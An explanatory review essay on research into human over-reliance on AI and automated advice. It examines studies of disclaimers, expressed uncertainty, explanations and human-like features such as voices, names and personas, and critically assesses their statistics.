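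In the pathology study, experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. They moved further towards the AI's judgement under time pressure, by 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 without it. But the AI overturned 19 correct judgements in each condition. Rosbach and colleagues report that those errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points from the truth instead of 19.4. With so few cases and such varied errors, however, a gap of that size would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that time pressure increased reliance than that it made the resulting mistakes worse.

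Findings on expertise also conflict. In a study of mammogram readers by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of experience, but less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. In the 1998 study, however, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

These results may differ because the tasks differed. A radiologist who reads a wrong suggestion can compare it with their own reading of the scan, which improves with experience. A pilot who misses an event that the automation did not announce had no suggestion to check, and may have learned from years of reliable automation to look less often. The pathology study fits this explanation, since its experts also had explicit advice to judge, and the more experienced ones relied on it less. But only two of the 28 had less than five years'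 experience, and the study measured reliance on good and bad advice together, so it does not show that experience made them better at telling good advice from bad.

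## Do disclaimers and expressed doubt work when a chatbot sounds sure?

A chatbot tends to give right and wrong answers in the same fluent, assured tone, so the wording does little to help readers tell them apart. *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (Metzger, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 594 participants and a mock-up chatbot. The researchers varied whether people were warned beforehand that the chatbot might give wrong information, and whether it wrote in an authoritative style. The warning did not change how much people trusted the chatbot, but the authoritative style raised their trust. People who trusted it more were also more persuaded by it.

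Tone therefore affected trust more than a general warning given in advance did. But trust ratings can miss changes in behaviour, as with the drivers who kept their hands on the wheel more after a surprise but reported no less trust. Other researchers have counted what people did with a chatbot's answers, and put the disclaimer inside the answer, where it is harder to overlook.

### A reminder to verify the answer

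Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o, then a leading model. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered each question without advice, then read the advice and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

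One group saw the advice as GPT-4o had written it. For a second group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might lack the full context. A third group saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had generated with less certainty. The fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out for themselves.

The table shows how often people followed bad advice and rejected good advice, leaving out cases where their first answer already agreed with the advice. For the jars, people followed the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards the suggested number.

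| | Logic: followed bad advice | Logic: rejected good advice | Jars: followed bad advice | Jars: rejected good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Answer withheld | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic questions, only the disclaimer reduced both kinds of error. It also significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed, but that was the only significant result among twelve such comparisons, so it may be due to chance. On the jars, the disclaimer's clearest effect was that fewer people adopted a bad estimate almost completely (21%, down from 32%).

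Highlighting and withholding the answer did more to stop people following bad logic advice, but people in those groups also rejected more good advice. Withholding the answer worked especially badly with the jars. People had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and they rejected more than half of the good advice, perhaps because that step seemed like too much trouble.

The highlighting was also a poor guide to which statements were wrong. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. A word was marked red if GPT-4o had given it a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A word can have a low probability because several synonyms would fit equally well, and a wrong number can have a high probability. The result therefore doesn't show how people would respond to highlighting that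 reliably picked out errors.

None of the three changes significantly improved people's final answers. Part of the reason is that over-reliance, as Bo and colleagues measured it, included switching from one wrong logic answer to another. Participants were right only 36% of the time on their own, so many who followed bad advice had already been wrong. After reading the advice, participants were right 46% of the time. They would have been right 62% of the time if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and GPT-4o's.

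People's confidence in their logic answers also rose more after they followed bad advice or rejected good advice than after they made the right choice. Among people who followed the advice, only the disclaimer group gained less confidence from bad advice than from good. The disclaimer may have prompted them to examine the reasoning more closely, but it was the same for every answer, so it didn't indicate which ones were wrong.

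The experiment was an odd test of a reminder to verify, because the researchers had asked participants not to consult other sources. They could only reread the advice and think again. The reminder might be more useful in ordinary use, where people can look the answer up. But participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing it with longer use.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), gave students in a Canadian university database course a tutor based on GPT-4 for a real assignment, which 199 students completed. They answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them.

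The tutor often handled this question badly. After using it, students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1, while their confidence in their answer rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the disclaimers lost an average of 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others. A difference that large would arise by chance about six times in a hundred, so it is suggestive at best. Students who saw the disclaimers also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, which may mean they explained their thinking more.

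Both experiments suggest that a disclaimer can modestly reduce over-reliance, but neither tested the small permanent line under a chatbot's answer box. Their disclaimers were part of the reply, and the students' versions varied in wording. Varied wording may help, since people in the computer-security experiments got used to warnings more slowly when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

### A disclaimer that points to a doctor

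A reminder to verify an answer leaves people to decide how. Bickmore (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, tested a more concrete message. Thirty-two people each asked four medical questions to simulated voice assistants controlled by a hidden researcher. The answers came from Siri, Alexa or Google Home, and clinicians had judged that acting on them could cause harm. In one case, a person with asthma who took a blood thinner asked what to take for a headache, and the assistant listed aspirin and similar painkillers.

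After half of the answers, the assistant added that its information was no substitute for a doctor's advice. When participants then described what they would do, they chose to contact a doctor or other health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with the disclaimer (30%) and 4 of the 64 without it (6%). This effect was much larger than that of the reminders to verify. The disclaimer mentioned a doctor, and participants could not easily skip it because the assistant spoke it aloud. Making people take in a warning also made a difference in the sham-AI study.

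Across all conditions, people said they would follow the harmful advice in 54 of 128 cases, and Bickmore reports that the disclaimer had no effect on that choice. The disclaimer may therefore have moved some people to choose calling a doctor when they would otherwise have looked for more information, which would also have been fairly safe. Participants were also describing what they would do about someone else's imaginary problem, whereas calling a real doctor takes time and may cost money.

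The assistants also repeated each question before answering it, sometimes correctly and sometimes in a garbled form based on real speech-recognition errors. People said they would follow the harmful advice in 33 of 64 cases after a correct repetition and in 21 of 64 after a garbled one. A garbled repetition served as a warning that this particular answer might not fit the question. A correct repetition had the opposite effect, although the advice was just as dangerous. One participant explained that an assistant had seemed to understand the full question, and therefore seemed able to judge that the product was safe.

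### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional search engine, based on replies that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. A fourth group saw no AI answers. All participants could search the internet.

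One of the three groups with AI answers saw no expressions of doubt. For the other two, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with one. One group saw first-person phrases, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

People who saw no doubt from the AI gave the same answer as it did 81% of the time, compared with 75% for people who saw doubt expressed in the first person and 78% for people who saw it expressed impersonally. People who saw no doubt answered correctly 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the first-person group and 68% for the impersonal group. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group that saw no doubt, so Kim and colleagues concluded that the wording matters.

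The evidence that first-person doubt works better is weaker than this suggests. When the researchers compared the two wordings directly, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, the impersonal wording also made more difference to the answers it accompanied. It reduced agreement from 85% to 71%, while the first-person wording reduced it from 80% to 73%, a difference that could be chance. A further analysis separated the questions that the AI had answered correctly from those it had got wrong:

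| | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 78% | 65% |
| AI answers, never any doubt | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83% | 48% |

First-person doubt may have made people warier of the whole system, since participants who saw it also did better on wrong answers that came without any doubt. Impersonal doubt seems to have affected only the answers it accompanied. Participants' explanations fit this pattern. Those who saw first-person wording were more likely to attribute the doubt to the system's own limitations than those who saw impersonal wording (21% vs. 7%), who more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard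 question. But the groups were small and the analysis was exploratory, so the pattern needs a new test.

Either wording helped most when the AI was wrong, but even then people did worse than those with no AI. About half still gave the AI's wrong answer after reading that it was unsure, while 35% of people without the AI gave the same wrong answer.

The researchers added the doubt at random, so it carried no information about which answers were wrong. A chatbot that expressed doubt mainly about its errors could do better. First-person doubt lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points on right answers and raised it by about 8.4 on wrong ones. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, it should improve accuracy when the answers it accompanies have more than a 26% chance of being wrong, since 3/(3 + 8.4) is about 0.26. The impersonal wording lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on right answers and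 raised it by 15.2 on wrong ones, so its threshold is about 43%.

These thresholds are rough and leave out the apparent effect of first-person doubt on other answers, but they show why doubt that helps with a system that is wrong half the time might do harm with a much better one. If only 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and it expresses doubt about all of them, people would lose more right answers than they gained. The threshold would be lower where a wrong answer does far more harm than a needless search, as it may in medicine.

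Expressed doubt also led people to check answers more often. In the first-person group, 34% reported searching the internet themselves when the answer included doubt, compared with 23% when it didn't. Several participants said an uncertain answer had prompted them to open its links. Checking is better than simply distrusting the answer, because it can also confirm that the AI was right.

### When a chatbot answers a question people would have left blank

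When people don't know an answer, a chatbot gives them one to use instead of saying so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong.

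In the second experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and people with access to it 3% of the time. Among participants in the last three experiments who were not paid for accuracy, those without the AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, and those with access to it 9.2%. The third experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Among participants not paid for accuracy, confidence averaged 30 for those working alone and 76 for those who could ask the AI.

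People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them evidently gave up answers that they knew or would have guessed correctly.

The last three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining. The final two experiments reminded them of these terms with every question, and the last one displayed the AI's answer without waiting for a request:

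| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with the AI more accurate and somewhat more willing to say they didn't know, but they remained well below people working alone on both measures. They also consulted the AI slightly less often when using it was optional. Under the payment terms, an answer was worth giving only if it was more than 50% likely to be right. Based on the results when using the AI was optional, the average person with access to it would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average person without it.

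Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the chatbot was nearly always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. People who expect a chatbot to know about films have good reason to think its answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and to submit that answer even when a mistake loses them money. Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and by that standard many participants may not have over-relied. Marcoccia and colleagues also chose questions that would trip up this particular model. When they tested the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

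The experiments also don't show whether people followed the AI because it sounded sure or because it gave them an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test a version of the AI that hedged or one with a disclaimer. In the medical experiment, people often adopted wrong answers even when the AI had expressed doubt, which suggests that merely having an answer influences people. A direct test would give some people the film answers unchanged and others the same answers beginning with "I'm not sure, but", then count how many in each group declined to answer. A third group could be told only that the AI did not know.

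### Do explanations make wrong answers more convincing?

A chatbot can also sound sure by giving reasons. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this on people who knew enough to follow the reasons but probably not enough to check them. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its working before it answers, had answered eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam, getting four right and four wrong. High-school graduates judged these answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

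There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full working, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. Palod and colleagues defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which appears in the last column:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
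|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Full working | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Summary of working | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

Palod and colleagues concluded that seeing the model's working or a one-sided argument persuades people without informing them and increases false trust, but their figures don't support this well. By their measure, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Seeing the full working raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, so it appears to have helped somewhat. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points, and with about 100 such judgements in each group, a difference of up to about 14 points could be chance.

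Showing people arguments on both sides gave the most promising result. They accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation, but the drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54% to 47%, could also be due to chance. If a larger study confirmed the drop, two-sided arguments would have an advantage over a disclaimer because they give the reader specific reasons to doubt a particular answer.

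The evidence better supports a narrower worry, that people may trust an answer too much when they like its explanation. When participants found the model's full working helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged correctly 67% of the time. So feeling that they understood the reasoning did not mean the answer was right. However, participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called the working helpful because they had already decided to accept it.

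Earlier studies also disagree about how explanations affect trust. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that some found that even incorrect explanations raised trust, while others found that nonsensical or inaccurate ones could reduce it. The results may differ because an obviously bad argument exposes a wrong answer, while a plausible one hides the error from someone who can't check it.

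### Can a disclaimer backfire by seeming honest?

People can seem more trustworthy when they admit their limits, and the same may be true of a chatbot with a disclaimer. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) proposes that some people take AI disclaimers as signs of honesty and so trust the system more. Its evidence comes from 52 people who rated short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Each passage had either no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top.

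Where the disclaimer appeared had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. That question was also a poor measure, because people rated a disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average even when there wasn't one, compared with averages of 3.23 to 3.40 when there was. Todkar does not report whether trust was higher with a disclaimer than without. The evidence for the honesty explanation is participants' remarks, such as one person's comment that the AI seemed aware of its limitations. The passages in that part of the study were also about AI systems in general, so participants weren't judging a chatbot's answer to a question of their own.

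Several larger experiments tested the idea more fairly by comparing trust with and without a warning. In the experiment by Metzger and colleagues, information about the chatbot's limits neither raised nor lowered trust. Bo, Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between students who saw the tutor's disclaimers and those who did not. Kim and colleagues had expected that expressed doubt might increase trust by making the system seem more human or transparent, but it had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

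In that last study, people who saw no expressed doubt rated the system's trustworthiness at 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.86 in the first-person group and 4.00 in the impersonal group. Allowing for chance, the effect of impersonal doubt could be anywhere from a drop of about 0.1 to a rise of about 0.3. A large average increase is unlikely, but a small one is possible. People who saw first-person doubt were less willing to use the system again, which is the opposite of what the honesty explanation predicts.

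Bickmore's interviews suggest that some people also react to disclaimers in opposite ways, which an average may not show. One participant liked the spoken disclaimer because "real companies always have a disclaimer", while another found the advice more credible without it. A third thought the company was only protecting itself. When participants chose which assistant they would use again, 17 of the 32 picked one that had given the disclaimer, about as many as would be expected if the disclaimer made no difference.

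Some of those participants also thought the disclaimer made the assistant seem more professional, but did not trust its medical information any more because of it. A person can reasonably regard a chatbot as honest about its limits and therefore check its answers more carefully. A disclaimer that raises trust in the product backfires only if that trust leads people to follow more wrong answers. In the logic experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, people who saw a disclaimer followed fewer wrong answers, although the difference was only borderline significant.

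A disclaimer is also weaker evidence of honesty when it is common. If only careful companies displayed one, users would have some reason to trust those companies more. Once nearly every chatbot carries a similar line, users can't use it to tell careful companies from careless ones, so any benefit to a chatbot's reputation should shrink.

Expressed doubt could also backfire by making people trust the other answers more. One participant in the medical experiment relied on the links when the AI seemed unsure and otherwise assumed it was usually right, but half of the answers without doubt were wrong too. On average, though, people in the two groups that saw some doubt were no worse than people who saw none at catching wrong answers that expressed no doubt.

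The danger may be greater with a chatbot that is usually right about when to be unsure. Its users would have good reason to trust its confident answers, just as operators have reason to trust that nothing is wrong when a good alarm is silent. But the chatbot would sound equally confident when it failed to recognize an error, and users would have learned to rely on that tone.

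## Do human-like features raise trust beyond what a system earns?

A machine can resemble a capable person by sounding sure. Many machines also have a name, a voice, a face or a friendly manner, and refer to themselves as "I". None of these features makes their output more accurate. If they raise trust anyway, people may trust the machine more than its performance justifies and take a warning about it less seriously.

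### From a human voice to a capable mind

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) argue that people's trust in a machine depends on whether they attribute a mind to it, meaning the capacity to think and feel. People give others more credit for a success that took foresight and planning than for one that took no thought. By the same reasoning, a car that appears to sense and anticipate traffic should seem a better driver than one that appears mindless. A name or a voice makes it easier to imagine that the car has a mind.

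Attributing a mind to a machine is different from liking it. Waytz and colleagues give the example of a military robot built to kill. If it appears able to plan, it should seem more lethal, and people would trust it more to do its job without liking it any better. People can also judge a machine competent without attributing a mind to it, as they do with a pocket calculator.

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant is now called Nora and asks about the weekend. The bookkeeper may enjoy using Nora more but still check every total, or may trust the totals only because the last forty were right. Attributing a mind to Nora would add a different kind of expectation, for example that it would query a £90,000 stationery bill as a human clerk would. The bookkeeper has never seen the assistant query anything, so that expectation comes entirely from experience of clerks. Such trust is risky because it covers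 situations in which the assistant has no track record.

In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) expect human-like looks to have a weak and short-lived effect on trust. In their theory, people trust a machine to the extent that they can predict when it will err. A human-like face doesn't help them predict errors, so any trust it inspires at first should fade as people see results. They cite an experiment in which novices trusted robots with human-like head movements more, but only until they better understood what the robots could do. If a machine seldom fails, though, users may wait a long time for a result that corrects their trust.

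### A self-driving car called Iris

Waytz and colleagues tested their theory on 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter described its features, suggested when to use them and explained what was about to happen. A third group had the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris and given a female identity, and a recorded human voice delivered nearly the same script.

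After a six-minute course, the drivers rated their cars. Drivers with Iris rated its mind higher than drivers with the unnamed self-driving car did, based on four questions such as how smart the car was and how well it could anticipate events. The difference was 0.65 standard deviations. But they did not like their car significantly more or report significantly more trust in it.

About six minutes into a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit the car. The researchers designed the crash to be unavoidable, though one person avoided it. They measured the rise in each driver's heart rate, and 42 students watched videos and rated how startled the drivers looked. On these two measures combined, drivers with Iris were calmer than those with the unnamed car by 0.68 standard deviations, and they blamed the car and its makers less by 0.44 standard deviations.

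The Association for Psychological Science wrote in *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust* that drivers with Iris reported more trust, and the paper's discussion makes the same claim. These drivers did report more trust than people driving the ordinary car, but the difference between them and people with the unnamed self-driving car could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The two self-driving cars did differ significantly in "overall trust", but that score combined the questionnaire with the measures of calmness.

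Calmness is an uncertain sign of trust. A pleasant voice may relax people whatever they think of the car's driving. The two measures of calmness, heart rate and startle, were also only weakly correlated (0.28). On the questionnaire, people reported much more trust in the unnamed self-driving car than in the ordinary car, but they were no calmer when it crashed.

Iris's voice may also have given drivers a sensible reason to think the car was capable. In the unnamed car, a human experimenter explained upcoming events, whereas Iris announced them itself, so drivers could reasonably conclude that it could anticipate them. Waytz and colleagues found that ratings of the car's mind statistically accounted for the differences in overall trust. But that analysis included the ordinary car, so the result may largely reflect the difference between a car that steers itself and one that does not.

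The experiment did not test over-trust. Nobody warned the drivers that Iris would fail, and the crash was the other driver's fault, so blaming Iris less was a fair judgement. The researchers also measured how long drivers looked away from the simulator, which would have been a better sign of reliance. Drivers looked away less than 3% of the time in both self-driving cars, too little to reveal a difference.

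### Does trust last longer when a human-like adviser gets worse?

If human-like features cause over-trust, people should keep trusting a human-like machine for longer as its performance falls. De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) tested this in three experiments in *Almost Human*. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like agents declined less, an effect they call trust resilience. The effect was larger under greater uncertainty. When the agents also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared.

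Resilient trust, which falls less after errors, is useful when a system's advice worsens only briefly, but it leaves people more exposed when the decline lasts. Suppose a computer and an avatar are both right 90% of the time, and a user trusts each of them at 90 out of 100. Both then fall to 50% accuracy, and the user's trust drops to 60 for the computer and 75 for the avatar. The user now over-trusts the computer by 10 points and the avatar by 25. If both soon recover to 90%, however, the user under-trusts the computer by 30 points and the avatar by only 15.

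The result on trust repair suggests that a machine's behaviour after an error may affect trust as much as its appearance does. This is consistent with the robot experiments in which acknowledging an error raised trust.

A later experiment, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, did not clearly reproduce the resilience. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words, first alone and then with a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer. The recommendations were right 100%, 67.5%, 50% or 0% of the time. Trust declined differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. Each participant met every agent at every level of reliability, so each combination had only six words if the researchers divided the words evenly. That gave people little time to build trust that could outlast the errors, so the experiment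 casts doubt on the original finding but does not refute it.

### Voices, pronouns and small talk

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn et al., 2024) tested the effects of a voice and the word "I" separately, with 2,165 people in the United States. Participants asked a simulated language model twenty preset questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a computer-generated voice read them. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and were otherwise identical.

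People who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like and its answers as more accurate. The content was the same, so the higher accuracy ratings came from the voice alone. But the voice did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. Participants never had to act on the answers, so the experiment did not test whether the voice increases reliance.

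The pronoun "I" had a narrower effect. It did not make the system seem more human-like, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" may sound like an expert on medication and like someone with an opinion on careers. They also suspect that people stopped noticing the opening phrase, which was the same every time. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, "I" was part of an expression of doubt, and if anything it made people more cautious. The pronoun's effect therefore seems to depend on what the rest of the sentence conveys.

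Participants who thought the system more human-like also tended to rate it as more trustworthy. This doesn't prove that one causes the other, because the voice raised ratings of human-likeness without raising ratings of trustworthiness. People who readily see human qualities in machines may rate more generously in general.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people found false health information more credible when the chatbot giving it was more conversational. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

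Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style weakened people's belief that machines lack intuition and a human touch. On this account, small talk removes a reason to doubt the machine, which is slightly different from persuading people that it is clever. Sundar also points out that a conversational answer seems tailored because it addresses the user's exact question. It could seem tailored even to a user who doesn't think the chatbot has a mind.

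The researchers also showed some people a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them could choose whether to click it, and the others had to click it before going on. The rest had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone was not enough to lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked to check. Those people were also less likely to accept the false claim. When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants checked.

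Some of the people who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, so the button may account for only part of the effect. The chatbot was also wrong every time, so any loss of trust was an improvement. A fuller test would include correct answers, to see whether checking restores trust in them.

*The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) found no such advantage for a friendly chatbot. In the study, 57 people read a simulated conversation about coffee and heart health in one of two styles. The friendly version used emojis and humour, and added that filtered coffee was "tastier too", while the scientific version used statistics and technical terms. One of the three replies in each conversation contained an error that people could find by opening the linked sources.

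The chatbot's style made no significant difference to how often people agreed with it, how many questions they answered correctly or how much they trusted it. The study was small, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It also compared two human roles, since other people mostly labelled the scientific persona a health expert and often labelled the friendly one an online influencer. A friendly manner may make a machine seem more human but less qualified.

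The researchers reported that people opened source pages more often with the friendly persona, which would be the opposite of over-trust. But 38 of the 57 participants clicked no links, while four opened source pages more than 20 times, so a few people could have produced the difference. People with low health literacy instead clicked more links with the scientific persona. Some participants had found that persona hard to understand, which may have led them to check the sources.

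### Seeming human without seeming more able

In Waytz and colleagues' theory, human-likeness makes a machine seem more competent, which raises trust, so it matters which human qualities people attribute to the machine. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people in the United States to rate how capable ChatGPT was of ten states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to feeling, such as happiness and fear. The same people also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own.

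People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched to its answer more often, while those who attributed more feeling to it switched somewhat less often. People who believed more strongly that ChatGPT was conscious also switched slightly less often (a correlation of −0.10), but they reported more trust in its advice when asked about trust in general (0.25). Someone who measured only stated trust would have concluded that believing a chatbot is conscious makes people rely on it more.

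These are correlations, because the researchers did not vary how intelligent or emotional ChatGPT seemed. The task was also factual, and seeming to have feelings might matter more when a system gives advice about relationships. Still, the results are consistent with the Iris experiment, where three of the four questions about the car's mind concerned being smart, anticipating and planning. Iris may have kept drivers calm because it seemed intelligent, and a car that only seemed to have feelings might not have.

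*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) separated human-likeness from competence more directly. In this experiment, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version of the chatbot had a name, a human emoji, an informal style and varying response speeds, and gave warm replies with follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual style.

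The human-like version raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. It did not significantly affect how intelligent or competent people thought the chatbot was, or how many points they entrusted to it in a game with real rewards. The average number of points entrusted differed by 0.002 standard deviations between the two versions, and the researchers could rule out a difference of 0.2 or more. People did send more messages to the human-like version.

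Some countries differed from the average. Human-like design raised stated trust in Brazil, while in Japan the version with human-like design features but a neutral manner lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because each version had about 100 people per country. A trust game also mainly tests whether people expect a partner to be fair, rather than correct. Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to follow advice, and the researchers caution that the result may not hold for medical or financial questions.

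Earlier research suggests the effects are small and inconsistent. Cohn and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis of robot studies by Roesler and colleagues as evidence that human-likeness is associated with trust. Carter and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies published between 1996 and 2005, in which a human-like face explained only about 2% of the variation in both stated trust and behaviour. Yee and colleagues worried that even this small effect might come from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Later experiments with a bomb-disposal robot, a drone and an industrial robot found no effect on behaviour. In another experiment, a photograph of a young female doctor made younger people rely more on a medical app, but a picture of a doctor suggests expertise as well as humanity.

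People sometimes rate a more human-like figure more highly without being more influenced by it. The review *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Lee and Nass in which students saw the opinions of fictional participants in a text box, beside a stick figure or from an animated character. The students rated the animated character as the most trustworthy and competent, but conformed most to the text box. In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot. The robot's appearance, whether human, mechanical or something in between, made no difference to how far the statement misled them.

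### Human-like features alongside a warning

None of these experiments varied both a human-like feature and an explicit warning of how the machine would fail. Liao and Sundar came closest, varying both the chatbot's manner and whether an icon warned that it might be wrong. But McVerry reports the two effects separately, so it is unclear whether the icon helped less when the chatbot was chattier. The earlier experiment by Metzger and colleagues crossed a warning with an authoritative style, which is different from a human-like one.

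Carter and colleagues gave everyone the same warning and varied only the human-like features. Their 93 participants identified ships through a simulated periscope with advice from a system called SAM, which had a male voice. The researchers told them that SAM was "not 100% accurate", and that it worked well in clear conditions but poorly in haze and even worse in fog, especially at long range. SAM was right half the time, and participants learned after each of the 96 ships whether their own answer was correct.

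The warning was unusually informative. SAM was right about every ship in clear conditions, half in haze and none in fog. It was right about two-thirds of nearby ships and one-third of distant ones. Together these rates imply that, in haze, it was right about all nearby ships and wrong about all distant ones. Someone who paid attention to visibility and distance could therefore have learned to predict every error.

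SAM appeared to some participants as a humanoid robot and to others as a camera lens. Its voice either stayed flat, rose and fell at random, or rose only on the part of the advice that was wrong, as a person's voice might rise in doubt. Participants who heard this last voice first practised recognizing the signal, which warned them about the specific case and was never wrong.

| SAM's voice | Rated human-likeness | Stated trust | Score for telling good advice from bad |
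|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.93 | 4.55 | 2.06 |
| Rose and fell at random | 1.65 | 4.90 | 2.16 |
| Rose when the advice was wrong | 2.02 | 5.39 | 4.54 |

The score in the last column is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. Accepting 85% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice gives a score of about 2.1, and accepting 99% and 1% gives about 4.7. The random rises and falls made SAM seem more human but did not help people judge its advice. The meaningful ones helped a lot, even though everyone had heard the general warning and could see the fog.

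SAM's appearance made no difference to trust or to the score, but this was a weak test, because participants did not find the humanoid robot any more human-like than the lens. Another 17 people rated the robot as much more human-like, but only when they saw both pictures.

The random voice is the better test of whether a human-like feature undermines a warning, but the difference in stated trust between it and the flat voice was inconclusive. The score can't show whether this happened either, because it measures how well people distinguish good advice from bad, not how readily they accept advice in general. Someone who accepted 95% of the right advice and 33% of the wrong would also score about 2.1, so the more human voice could have led people to follow more of SAM's mistakes without changing their score.

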